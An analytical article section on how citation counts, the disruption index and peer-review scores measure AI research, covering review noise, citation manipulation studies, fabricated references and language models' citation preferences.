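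The study probably misses some uses of models, because authors may cite a model once in the introduction and use it later without citing it again. The classifier would label that citation as background. The team corrected for false positives but not for these misses, which they expect to matter less. They had full texts only for open-access papers and weighted the results to represent the rest.

The study deliberately left out "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, because it proposed an architecture without releasing a trained model that people could verifiably use. Yet BERT is a transformer, as are most of the language models in the study, so every scientist who fine-tunes BERT depends on the 2017 paper, whether or not they cite it. The same approach can also overstate influence, because a researcher who used ResNet might have done almost as well with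 VGG16, an older network that is also among the most adopted.

### The disruption index

Another way to learn more from citations is to look at what else the citing authors cite. The disruption index, or CD index, measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on or together with it. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) gives a clear definition, which divides later papers into three groups:

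- *I*: papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references.
- *J*: papers that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *K*: papers that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

If *N* is the number of papers in each group, the index is

CD = (*N*ᴵ − *N*ᴶ) / (*N*ᴵ + *N*ᴶ + *N*ᴷ)

The disruption index ranges from −1 to 1. A high value suggests that the paper displaced its predecessors, and a negative value suggests that it consolidated them. Suppose 70 papers cite a paper but none of its references, 30 cite the paper and at least one of its references, and 100 cite only the references. The index is (70 − 30)/200 = 0.2. If the 70 and the 30 were swapped, the citation count would still be 100, but the index would be −0.2. The index therefore adds information that citation counts lack, although it doesn't measure the size of a paper's influence.

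Citing a very popular paper distorts the index. If the paper above also cited ResNet, more than 200,000 other papers could enter group *K*, and the index would fall to about 0.0002 even if groups *I* and *J* stayed the same. Many AI papers cite ResNet, Adam or the transformer paper, so their scores will tend to be close to zero.

The index became widely known in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. Part of that trend seems to come from gaps in the data. If a database has no references for a paper, groups *J* and *K* are empty and the index is *N*ᴵ/*N*ᴵ = 1, the highest possible score. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) shows that such records became a smaller share of the data over time, which lowered the average. Without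 them, the decline disappears for papers and shrinks for patents. A random sample of 100 such papers and patents suggested that many had no recorded references only because of database errors.

Missing references are common. *Dimensions* (2023), which describes how to calculate the index for a whole database, found 13 million publications with no references listed, and these had many of the highest scores. Researchers now usually leave such papers out. For AI, this could exclude many papers because OpenAlex is missing so many reference lists.

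Longer reference lists also lower the index. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) makes this point by rewriting the formula as

CD = CDⁿᵒᵏ / (1 + *R*)

where CDⁿᵒᵏ is the index without group *K*, that is (*N*ᴵ − *N*ᴶ)/(*N*ᴵ + *N*ᴶ), and *R* is *N*ᴷ divided by *N*ᴵ + *N*ᴶ. The top of the fraction can't go beyond −1 or 1, but *R* has no upper limit. As authors write more papers with longer reference lists, *R* grows and the index moves towards zero, even if new work is as original as ever. Dropping group *K* is only a partial solution. According to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), habits such as citing one's own earlier papers also increase group *J*. Ranking papers only against others from the same year avoids the false trend, but then the index can't show whether science as a whole has changed.

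Fang and Evans raise a different objection, about what a high disruption score means. They found that 74% of the citations that count towards disruption come from papers that cite a work without citing either its references or the papers that built on it. An AI researcher who cites layer normalisation in this way has adopted a component and probably never considered citing the earlier work on normalisation, so the citation is not evidence that layer normalisation displaced that work.

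Fang and Evans propose separate scores for foundations, extensions and generalisations. A citation is foundational if the citing paper also cites more of the work's successors than its predecessors, extensional if it cites more predecessors, and generalising if it cites neither. The transformer paper cites LSTM as a foundation, alongside many of LSTM's extensions. The foundation score was better than the disruption index at picking out Nobel Prize-winning papers, while the generalisation score favoured reviews. Fang and Evans find that generalising citations have become more common since the early 1990s, as researchers produced more software, datasets and other reusable tools. Most of the AI papers on *Nature*'s list describe such tools, so high disruption scores for them would probably reflect how easily other people can reuse the work more than which older ideas it replaced.

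## Quality and its relation to citations

Research quality is experts' judgement of how sound, original and significant a paper is, whereas influence, including the kind the disruption index is meant to detect, depends on what other researchers do after the paper appears.

Conference review forms break the judgement of a paper into parts. Reviewers for NeurIPS in 2014 had to consider whether a paper's claims were well supported and whether the paper was clear, original and significant. The form explained significance partly by asking whether other people were likely to use the ideas or build on them, so reviewers were forecasting influence on that point. Judging soundness does not require a forecast, because a gap in a proof is there regardless of how many people cite the paper.

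Reviewers seem to give a lot of weight to their forecast of a paper's influence. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that overall ratings at ICLR correlated most strongly with reviewers' scores for contribution, followed by their scores for soundness.

Experts also disagree, which makes a paper's quality hard to define. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) defines it as whatever the reviewers' judgments of a paper have in common. That can be measured, but it would count a mistake that every reviewer makes as quality. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that would always agree but be wrong, because both pick papers by the number of references.

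### A neglected paper and a flawed dataset

In 1980 Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, published an article about delayed recognition, which happens when a paper is taken up only long after it is published. Such papers are called sleeping beauties. Later research confirmed that this happens, and *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) found that the most extreme cases often become important in a discipline other than their own. Although Garfield was right, his article had only 10 citations by 2004, according to *Forsaking your own* (2025), and got another 20 between 2007 and 2010.

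Cases like this are known only because somebody eventually noticed them. There is no way to count the sound papers that nobody ever takes up, because they look the same in a citation database as bad ones.

ImageNet, the dataset of labelled images on *Nature*'s list, is close to the opposite case. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in its validation set, which researchers use to compare models, were wrong. A model could score higher by repeating the errors. Researchers kept using ImageNet largely because everyone else had, and a shared test lets them compare new scores with earlier ones even if it has faults, so their citations are evidence that they used the dataset rather than that they trusted its labels.

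A reviewer could mark ImageNet down for soundness and give it top marks for significance, and it would still be good work by most standards. A single score, or a single word like "quality", hides this difference. MMBench, a benchmark for models that handle images and text, had an average rating of 5.25 out of 10 when a conference rejected it, but it had 1,618 citations by December 2025. Its reviewers may have found real faults, and it may also have been the test that people needed.

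### Review scores and later citations

Individual cases show that a paper's citation count can fail to reflect its quality, but not how often this happens. AI is a good field in which to study this because its conferences collect numerical review scores for thousands of papers, including rejected ones, and ICLR makes its scores public.

Cortes and Lawrence chaired the selection of papers for NeurIPS 2014 and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. The two sets of average scores had a correlation of 0.55. To see where the disagreement came from, the chairs modelled each score as

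*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

where *f*ᵢ is the part of paper *i*'s score that all reviewers share, *b*ⱼ is how generous reviewer *j* is in general, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The variances came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After an adjustment for generosity, then, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion.

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence looked up Semantic Scholar citation counts for papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but had trouble identifying good ones.

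Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) did a similar study of ICLR 2020 in *An Open Review of OpenReview*. They divided each paper's citations by the number of days it had been online and compared ranks rather than raw values. The rank correlation was 0.46 across all submissions, 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected papers. It was about zero for spotlights and talks, though there were only 155 of those. Most of these papers had been public for about a year, so the study measured early attention more than lasting influence.

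Both studies are now dated, because they describe conferences that were a fraction of their present size and had different reviewers and rating scales. More recently, researchers have studied whether anybody can predict citations better than reviewers do.

### Authors as judges of their own papers

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey at ICML 2023 in which 1,342 authors with several submissions ranked their own papers by perceived quality, covering 2,592 papers in total. The researchers then counted the citations that 1,527 of these papers received between July 2023 and November 2024. Authors' top-ranked papers received 20 citations on average, twice as many as their bottom-ranked papers.

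Comparing two papers by the same person removes most of the effect of fame and some of the effect of topic. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author, compared with 14 that had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions.

The table compares each author's top and bottom papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the final review score.

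| Papers | Ordered by | Mean citations, top | Mean citations, bottom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| Accepted | review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Rejected | author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Rejected | review score | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.8 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do, but for accepted papers the evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap in mean citations between the highest- and lowest-ranked papers is statistically significant for authors' rankings and not for review scores, but that doesn't show that one gap is larger than the other. The most-cited paper in the data, with 979 citations, also has a large effect. It was its authors' first choice but had a lower review score than their other submissions. Because the comparison covers 280 authors, this paper adds about 3.5 citations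 to the mean of whichever group it falls in. If it had received the highest review score instead, the gap for review scores would be about 15, which is larger than the gap for authors' rankings (assuming that the paper it swapped places with had few citations). The medians are also much closer than the means, at 8 citations for the accepted papers that authors ranked highest and 6 for those they ranked lowest.

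The result for rejected papers is more reliable, because the comparison covers 343 authors and no paper in it has more than 253 citations. Authors seem to know something about their rejected papers that reviewers miss, though it may not be quality. More than a quarter of the papers were on arXiv before the submission deadline, so some authors had already seen how people received them. Authors may also promote their favourites. Su and colleagues think promotion at the conference is an unlikely cause, because the gap was already there in the first two months after it opened, too soon for new papers to cite what people had heard there. But authors could still have promoted their preprints in the months before.

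The rankings had no consequences in 2023. ICML 2026 was the first conference to use them in its decisions. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that authors may now have reasons to rank a graduating student's paper above a better one.

### Ratings against three kinds of outcome

A raw citation count is only one possible measure, and *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with three. The researchers trained a language model, also called ReviewGuard, to give higher ratings to papers that later attract more citations. They tested it on papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published, and compared its ratings with those of the original human reviewers.

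| Outcome | Human reviewers | ReviewGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Raw citation count | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Percentile rank within research area and year | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Standing of the venue that later published the paper | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The rank correlations are slightly lower for citation counts adjusted for area and year than for raw counts, so some of the agreement with raw counts came from popular topics and older papers. The correlation with later venue is also lower, but this is harder to interpret because the researchers sorted venues into only four tiers, and a coarse measure lowers a correlation by itself.

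The figures apply to the 1,000 most-cited of 2,365 such papers, a group nobody could pick out without already knowing their citation counts. On all 2,365 papers, the model's correlation with raw counts was 0.61.

The reported correlation of 0.49 between human ratings and citations also looks doubtful. When Rasool and colleagues divided the 1,000 papers into tenths by citations, the average human rating was 5.32 in the most-cited tenth and 5.06 in the least-cited. A correlation of 0.49 would normally put these averages about 1.8 standard deviations apart. For a gap of only 0.26 points to be that large, nearly all the ratings would have to lie within a few tenths of a point of one another, which is implausible on a ten-point scale. Among accepted papers, the study reports a correlation of only 0.18, in line with the older studies.

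### Why the correlation shrinks among accepted papers

A low correlation among accepted papers is partly what anyone should expect, even if reviewers are good. Height helps in basketball, but it predicts little about who scores most among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Conferences likewise accept papers with high scores, which leaves a narrow range of scores to compare. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If *r* is the correlation in the whole pool and *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of scores in the selected group divided by the spread in the pool, the correlation within the group is about

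*r*′ = *r* × *u* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

ICLR accepted about 26.5% of submissions in 2020, and 6% of submissions became spotlights or talks. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepted the highest-scoring papers, the formula gives the correlation that selection alone would leave in each group.

| ICLR 2020 papers | Spread of scores relative to the pool | Expected from selection alone | Observed |
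|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Accepted posters | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Rejected papers | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Selection alone would explain the whole drop among posters. This calculation is rough because area chairs sometimes overrule the scores, but it means the 0.17 is not evidence that reviewers cannot tell good papers apart.

The same applies to NeurIPS 2014. If the correlation in the whole pool had been 0.30, it would have been about 0.22 among rejected papers, which is what Cortes and Lawrence found, and 0.15 among accepted ones. They found 0.05 among accepted papers, with a standard error of 0.05, so their figure is about two standard errors below the expected 0.15. This is some evidence that reviewers were worse at judging the better papers, but it is much weaker than the contrast between 0.05 and 0.22 suggests.

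Sampling can also widen the range of scores, which raises the correlation. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found a rank correlation of 0.57 between human scores and citations at ICLR 2025, with 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones. These correlations are far higher than the 2020 figures, but they drew about 30 papers from each score level, so very good and very bad papers were much more common than in a real conference. Their reliability estimates imply that scores in the sample were about 1.9 times as spread out as in the full pool. Correcting for this with the same formula lowers 0.57 to about 0.35. The result also rests on only 126 papers, all with a DOI and at least one citation.

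### Acceptance brings readers

Across all submissions, the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations is not reliable evidence that the scores are accurate, because the scores help to cause the citations. Higher scores make acceptance more likely, and acceptance gives a paper a talk or a poster, a place in the proceedings and a line naming the conference, which readers take as a recommendation.

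This effect could produce a sizeable correlation by itself. Suppose that scores decide acceptance, that exposure alone gives every accepted paper more citations than every rejected one, and that scores have no relation to citations within either group. The rank correlation across all submissions is then 3*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of papers accepted. With 26.5% accepted, that is 0.58, more than the 0.46 that Tran and colleagues measured. They attribute most of their overall correlation to exposure. The table above suggests that this is an overestimate, because selection also lowers the correlations within each group. However, the correlation among rejected papers is 0.22, well below the 0.35 that selection alone would leave, and exposure is a plausible reason for the difference.

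*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) estimates how much a paper's venue can affect its citations. It matches each language processing paper at a general machine learning conference with the three papers closest to it in content from that year's specialist language conferences. The papers at the general conferences had about 75% more citations. But papers with similar content can differ in quality, and the general conferences may have accepted the better ones.

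Authors also choose where to submit. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) points out that researchers who expect few citations may pick a less competitive conference, and that settling the matter would require an experiment that accepts papers at random. NeurIPS 2014 came close to running one. If the chairs had randomly chosen which decision to follow whenever the two committees disagreed, they could have compared accepted and rejected papers of about equal merit. Instead, they accepted any paper that either committee voted to accept.

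### What a low correlation shows

After these corrections, review scores and citations still seem to agree only moderately, with a correlation of perhaps 0.3 to 0.5 across a whole pool of submissions. Poor reviewing must be part of the reason the correlation is not higher. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS 2021 and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and a rerun would again have changed about half of the accepted list.

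Noise in review scores limits how strongly any other measure can correlate with them, and the maximum correlation is the square root of the scores' reliability. Huang and Zhou estimate that a paper's average ICLR 2025 score has a reliability of 0.66, so even a perfect measure of what reviewers collectively think would correlate with it at only 0.81. Noise of this size would lower a true correlation of 0.56 to 0.46, a reduction of less than a fifth.

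Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' first ratings of the same paper fell from 0.27 at ICLR 2023 to 0.19 at ICLR 2027, for which reviewers had rated 40,458 papers by early November. Given the number of reviews per paper in each year, this lowers the ceiling on the correlation between average review scores and citation counts from about three-quarters to about two-thirds. Through 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but fewer papers had clearly high scores and more were near the acceptance threshold, where ordinary disagreement decides the outcome. Review scores from 2027 will therefore be a poorer test of citation counts than those from 2023.

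Citations could be the weaker measure instead. If so, scores should agree better with some other outcome, but there is little sign of that so far. ReviewGuard's human ratings matched papers' later venues less well than they matched citations. In the ICML study, accepted papers that their authors ranked highest averaged 755 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and those ranked lowest averaged 347, about the same two-to-one ratio as for citations. But stars also measure attention, and nobody can measure influence directly.

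The remaining explanation is that review scores and citations measure different things. NeurIPS 2014 had a separate impact score because, according to its instructions, a technically strong paper might lead to little further work, while a flawed one might open a new direction. Among accepted papers, the impact score had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, three times the quality score's correlation. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects clear writing, which would also help a paper get cited.

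Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found no relation between review scores and a different kind of influence, how far a paper redirected later research. The correlation was −0.003 across 8,586 accepted ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Huang suggests that conferences select for rigour, immediate contribution and fit. However, the measure of redirection uses only citations between ICLR papers, and it puts one ICLR best-paper winner, on score-based generative models, at about the 26th percentile.

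I find this explanation the most convincing of the three, but it doesn't fully excuse the reviewers. The two NeurIPS committees' average quality scores had a correlation of 0.55, but their impact scores had a correlation of only 0.27. Reviewers can agree to a fair extent on how good a paper is, but much less on what impact it will have. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, are more optimistic. They describe the same conference's scores as moderately correlated with citations, probably because they are considering accepted and rejected papers together, and they expect better incentives for reviewers to strengthen that correlation.

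### What the declarations ask of evaluators

Researchers objected to using citation metrics as a stand-in for quality well before these studies. In December 2012, a group of editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which asks funders and employers not to judge individual articles or scientists by journal-based metrics, such as a journal's average citation rate. The equivalent shortcut in AI is to count papers at leading conferences, which Cortes and Lawrence warn against based on their own experiment.

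In 2015, five specialists in research evaluation published the Leiden Manifesto in *Nature*, setting out ten principles for using metrics. These include using numbers to support expert judgement instead of replacing it, letting the people under evaluation check the data, allowing for differences between fields, and avoiding false precision. The databases' disagreements over "Attention is all you need" show why an evaluator would want to let people check their data and avoid false precision.

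Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), formed in 2022, commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre, and to abandoning inappropriate uses of journal impact factors and the h-index. In AI, replacing citation counts with conference reviews would replace one noisy measure with another, and the reviews are getting noisier. CoARA presumably has in mind a panel that reads a few papers closely, rather than reviewers rating tens of thousands of them in a few weeks.

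Defenders of indicators have a good reply, which is that they agree with peer review much better for large groups of papers than for single ones. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in both review scores and citation counts comes from the quality of the laboratory behind a paper, and that everything else is independent noise. For single papers the correlation is then 0.1. For averages over *n* papers from each laboratory it is

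*n* / (*n* + 9)

which is 0.53 for 10 papers and 0.92 for 100. Vincent Traag and Ludo Waltman made this case in 2019 about Britain's national research assessment, where an official review had found low agreement between metrics and peer review for individual publications. Comparing whole institutions, they found that the two agreed quite well in physics, clinical medicine and public health. They did not single out computer science.

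As with the citations that databases lose, averaging reduces only random errors. If a laboratory is famous or works in a fashionable subfield, all its papers gain citations for that reason, and the average for a hundred of them will have the same bias as the count for one. Averaging also can't correct a list of the most-cited AI papers, because the list ranks each paper by its own count.

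## Citation counts as a target and a training signal

Averaging removes random errors, but some errors in citation counts are deliberate, because authors know that others judge them by the numbers. Goodhart's law states that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point in 1975 about British monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual short form.

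For citations, the mechanism is easy to write down. Split a paper's count into two parts:

*count* = *x* + *y*

A paper's citation count is *x* + *y*, where *x* is the number of citations it would have if nobody cared about counts and *y* is the number that exist because somebody wanted a higher count. If every paper had the same *y*, the ranking would stay the same, but differences in *y* can change it. If *y* varies between papers as much as *x* does, and independently of it, the correlation between the count and *x* falls from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

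### Planted and bought citations

Hiring committees look at citation counts. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked more than 30,000 academics at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities how they assess candidates for jobs and promotion. Most of the 574 who replied said they consider citations, and over 60% of those get the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Fewer than 2% replied, so the exact shares are uncertain, but candidates have an incentive to raise their counts as long as they believe committees check.

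Citing one's own papers is the easiest way to raise a citation count, but most self-citation is innocent because researchers build on their earlier work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, traced some of the citations in 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 through a network of co-authors. Between 7% and 10% went to the citing authors themselves or their past co-authors. Citation cartels, whose members agree to cite one another, are hard to tell from ordinary collaboration, since colleagues working on the same problem often cite one another anyway.

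Ibrahim and colleagues looked for implausible numbers of citations. Their c²-index is the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite a researcher at least *n* times. Among researchers with at least 100 citations in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database that closed in 2021, the 99th percentile is 12. Five suspicious Google Scholar profiles had values from 23 to 45. One scientist received exactly 45 citations from each of 45 papers, 2,025 in total, all in the same year. A three-page paper lists more than 200 references, 167 of them to a single author. Removing self-citations from a database would not remove any of these citations.

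The founder of a field may have a high c²-index without cheating, because people may cite dozens of the founder's papers together. The team therefore multiplied the index by the share of a researcher's citations that arrive in such bulk. No Nobel laureate scored above 2 on this adjusted index. Four scientists already involved in public scandals, such as an editor who manipulated peer review to gain citations, scored above 5, as did several hundred other people in the database.

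The team also tested Google Scholar directly by having ChatGPT write 20 articles on fake news, listing an invented person as an author, and uploading the articles to three preprint servers. Google Scholar soon credited this person with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, which is what 20 papers produce if each cites the other 19. The invented researcher ranked 36th among people who list "Fake News" as an interest. One server deleted the articles two weeks later, but their citations stayed in Google Scholar.

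One of the suspicious profiles led the team to a company that sells citations. They bought 50 for their invented researcher, and the citations arrived in five papers. Four of the papers were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry, and two of the five never mention any of their listed references in the text.

According to the team, nobody had documented bulk purchases before, but planted citations were already a known problem. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012) warned that Google Scholar counts citations from any type of document it indexes and offers no way to report a fraudulent one. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013), in *The Google Scholar Experiment*, raised citation counts by planting false papers.

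AI has some protection, because arXiv, its main preprint server, requires new users to have an institutional email address or an endorsement from another scientist. The invented researcher could not open an account there. But one warning sign, a large drop in citations from one database to another, works less well in AI. The suspicious authors lost 96% of their peak-year citations when the team looked them up in Scopus, compared with 43% for similar authors with normal profiles. An honest researcher's AI paper can also lose most of its citations when looked up in a different database, as the transformer paper shows.

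Fifty bought citations would raise the median NeurIPS poster from 14 citations to 64, which could help its author get a job, but would add only about 0.02% to the ResNet paper's highest count. This kind of fraud can therefore distort the records of individual researchers, but it is unlikely to change lists of the most-cited AI papers much.

Goodhart's law applies even without fraud. A group that wants citations can write a survey or release a dataset instead of doing harder work that fewer people would cite. Such work may be useful, and nobody can tell how much of it is done only for the citations.

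### References to works that do not exist

Language models have also made fabricated citations common. When asked for a source, a model can produce a plausible title, author list and venue for a paper that doesn't exist, and some authors copy these citations without checking them.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched for such references in all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. They worked in four steps:

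1. They extracted the reference lists from the PDFs, which gave 741,656 references.
2. They kept the references that mention arXiv or one of the field's own venues, because good lists of genuine papers exist for both.
3. A program compared each title with those lists and with two broader databases. It measured similarity as 1 − *d*/*L*, where *d* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other and *L* is the length of the longer title. It flagged a reference if no known title reached 0.9, so a 60-character title could contain six wrong characters and still pass.
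4. They checked the 2,950 papers with flagged references by hand. They counted a reference as invented if they could find no such work, or if at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, matched nothing reliable.

They found invented references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, 3.7% of papers contained one. Only a tenth of the papers the program flagged contained an invented reference, so the count depends heavily on manual checking. The count is also a minimum, because the second step discarded references to journals and other fields.

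NeurIPS has the same problem. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025. Its software looked up every reference on the web and in academic databases, and its staff checked the ones it couldn't find. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyses the 100 invented references they found in 53 papers. Most of these papers had only one or two, but one had 13. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, but two references still had placeholder text, including an author called "Firstname Lastname".

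Fabricated references have also become more common in other fields. An audit in *The Lancet* found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

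In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many references were invented without identifying which ones. They tried to match 111 million references from four collections of papers to known works. Some references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team used the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv. The team estimated that the four collections contained 146,932 invented references for 2025.

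These numbers are alarming, but invented references have little effect on citation rankings, because citing a paper that doesn't exist adds nothing to a real paper's count. If the scanned NeurIPS papers average as many references as the 2024 papers did, they contain roughly 266,000. Even if all 100 invented references had credited real papers by mistake, they would be 0.04% of the total.

There are two exceptions. Some invented references include the arXiv number of a real paper, so a database that matches by number could credit that paper. Others attribute an invented title to real researchers, whose citation totals could grow if a database accepts the reference. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were 22% less likely than genuine ones to name anyone with a publication record, but when they did, the researchers named had 58% more citations than those in comparable genuine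 references.

The damage to trust is more serious. A reference is supposed to let readers check a claim, and an invented one sends them looking for evidence that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained. Sakai and colleagues found an invented paper that has its own Google Scholar entry and citations from more than one published paper. Someone who copies that entry in good faith makes a false citation without using a language model, which is one reason Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties for authors.

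### What language models write in place of an author's citation

Papers with invented references probably also contain real references that a model suggested. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in such papers also lean towards prominent authors. These affect citation counts more than the invented ones do, because they credit work that exists.

Liu and colleagues tested how models' citations differ from people's. They took the 1,746 papers mentioned earlier, from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL 2025, and removed 63,944 sentences that contain citations, one at a time. For each gap, a model saw the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading, the sentences before and after, and the number of works cited in the missing sentence. It had to name the same number of real papers and write a replacement sentence. They tested six models, one each from OpenAI (GPT-5.1), Anthropic (Claude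 3.5 Haiku), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash), DeepSeek (V3.2), Meta (Llama 4 Maverick) and Alibaba (Qwen2.5-72B).

The study pairs each model sentence with a human sentence in exactly the same place, with the same number of citations. All the papers came out after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answer. Another model, which did not see the titles of the cited papers, labelled every human and machine sentence as "supporting", "contrasting" or "mentioning". "Contrasting" covers both disagreement and comparison with a rival method or a baseline. The labelling model's agreement with the majority of three human annotators was moderate (0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A second labelling model gave the same pattern.

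| | Human authors | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting citations | 19% | 11–17% |
| Supporting citations | 21% | 20–41% |
| Citations of oneself or a direct co-author | 7–10% | 0.5–1.6% |
| Average distance to cited authors, in co-authorship links | 3.40 | 3.65–3.89 |

The models weakened criticism more often than they invented it. They replaced contrasting human sentences with supporting ones in 12.5–31.1% of cases, and supporting sentences with contrasting ones in 3.6–7.6%. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference, so failure to find the right papers is not the main reason.

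The models also chose different papers from the authors. To support a claim, they cited papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the authors' choices. For contrast, they cited papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. Some of this follows from the study's design, because a model has no information about work that appeared after its training data, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. But age cannot explain all of it, because the contrasting citations had the largest age gap and the smallest gap in citation counts. For contrast, two of the models chose less-cited papers than the authors did.

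The team matched 87% of the human citations to a database record, but only 40–82% of the models' citations, and excluded the unmatched ones. They could measure distance for only about a quarter of the human citations, so the last two rows of the table represent well-connected researchers better than newcomers.

The experiment shows what models write when they fill a gap on their own. Authors who use a model can reject or rewrite its suggestions, so the difference is probably smaller in published papers than in the table. If it does carry over, the loss of criticism would not change citation counts, because a hostile citation counts the same as a friendly one, but the change in which papers are cited would. Citations would move from authors' friends to famous researchers they don't know, which would reduce one bias but add to the cumulative advantage of papers that are already well known.

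### A preference that models share

Models may favour famous papers because those papers appear often in training data, or because their input includes signs of fame such as venues and citation counts. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models still favour the same papers when those signs are removed.

The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. All had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was famous or unknown. The researchers kept each paper's title and abstract, invented the authors, randomized the year, and hid the venue and citation count. A model then received 30 of these papers at random and wrote a short review or position piece that cited at most ten of them. The researchers repeated this 120 times for each of eleven models from OpenAI, Google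 and Anthropic. In trials without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and no preference showed.

For comparison, the team simulated a selector that picked the same number of papers at random from the same lists. The twelve most-cited papers received 15.6% of that selector's citations and between 23.3% and 30.2% of the models'. Each paper appeared in about 30 lists. If a paper had a one-in-three chance of being cited each time, the chance of it going uncited in all 30 would be about 1 in 190,000, yet there were between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers that each model never cited.

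The models also tended to favor the same papers. The researchers calculated how much more or less often each model cited each paper than random choice would. The average correlation between two models on this measure was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for noise. Models from the same company were only a little more alike than models from different ones. Combining all eleven models equally removed just 28% of the excess overlap between their reference lists, and even the best combination left more than half.

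Eight experts did the same task with identical lists and the same limit, for 53 of the 120 prompts.

| On the same 53 prompts | Share of citations to the top 12 papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.7% | 1.6 |
| Experts, pooled | 18.9% | 2 |
| Eleven models | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |

The experts only picked papers, while the models also wrote prose, so the team had the models pick papers without writing. The models' citations were about as concentrated as before. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any preference the experts share is at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's.

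One person completed 41 of the 53 expert prompts, so the sample of human judgement is small. The experts' choices were also so inconsistent that two random halves of them had a correlation of about zero. Thirty papers on one topic may all be about equally worth citing, with people choosing among them to suit their argument. Or the models' choices may reflect a real difference that the experts didn't look for. The models favoured papers on core methods over applications, as human authors also seem to, since the most cited papers in AI are about methods.

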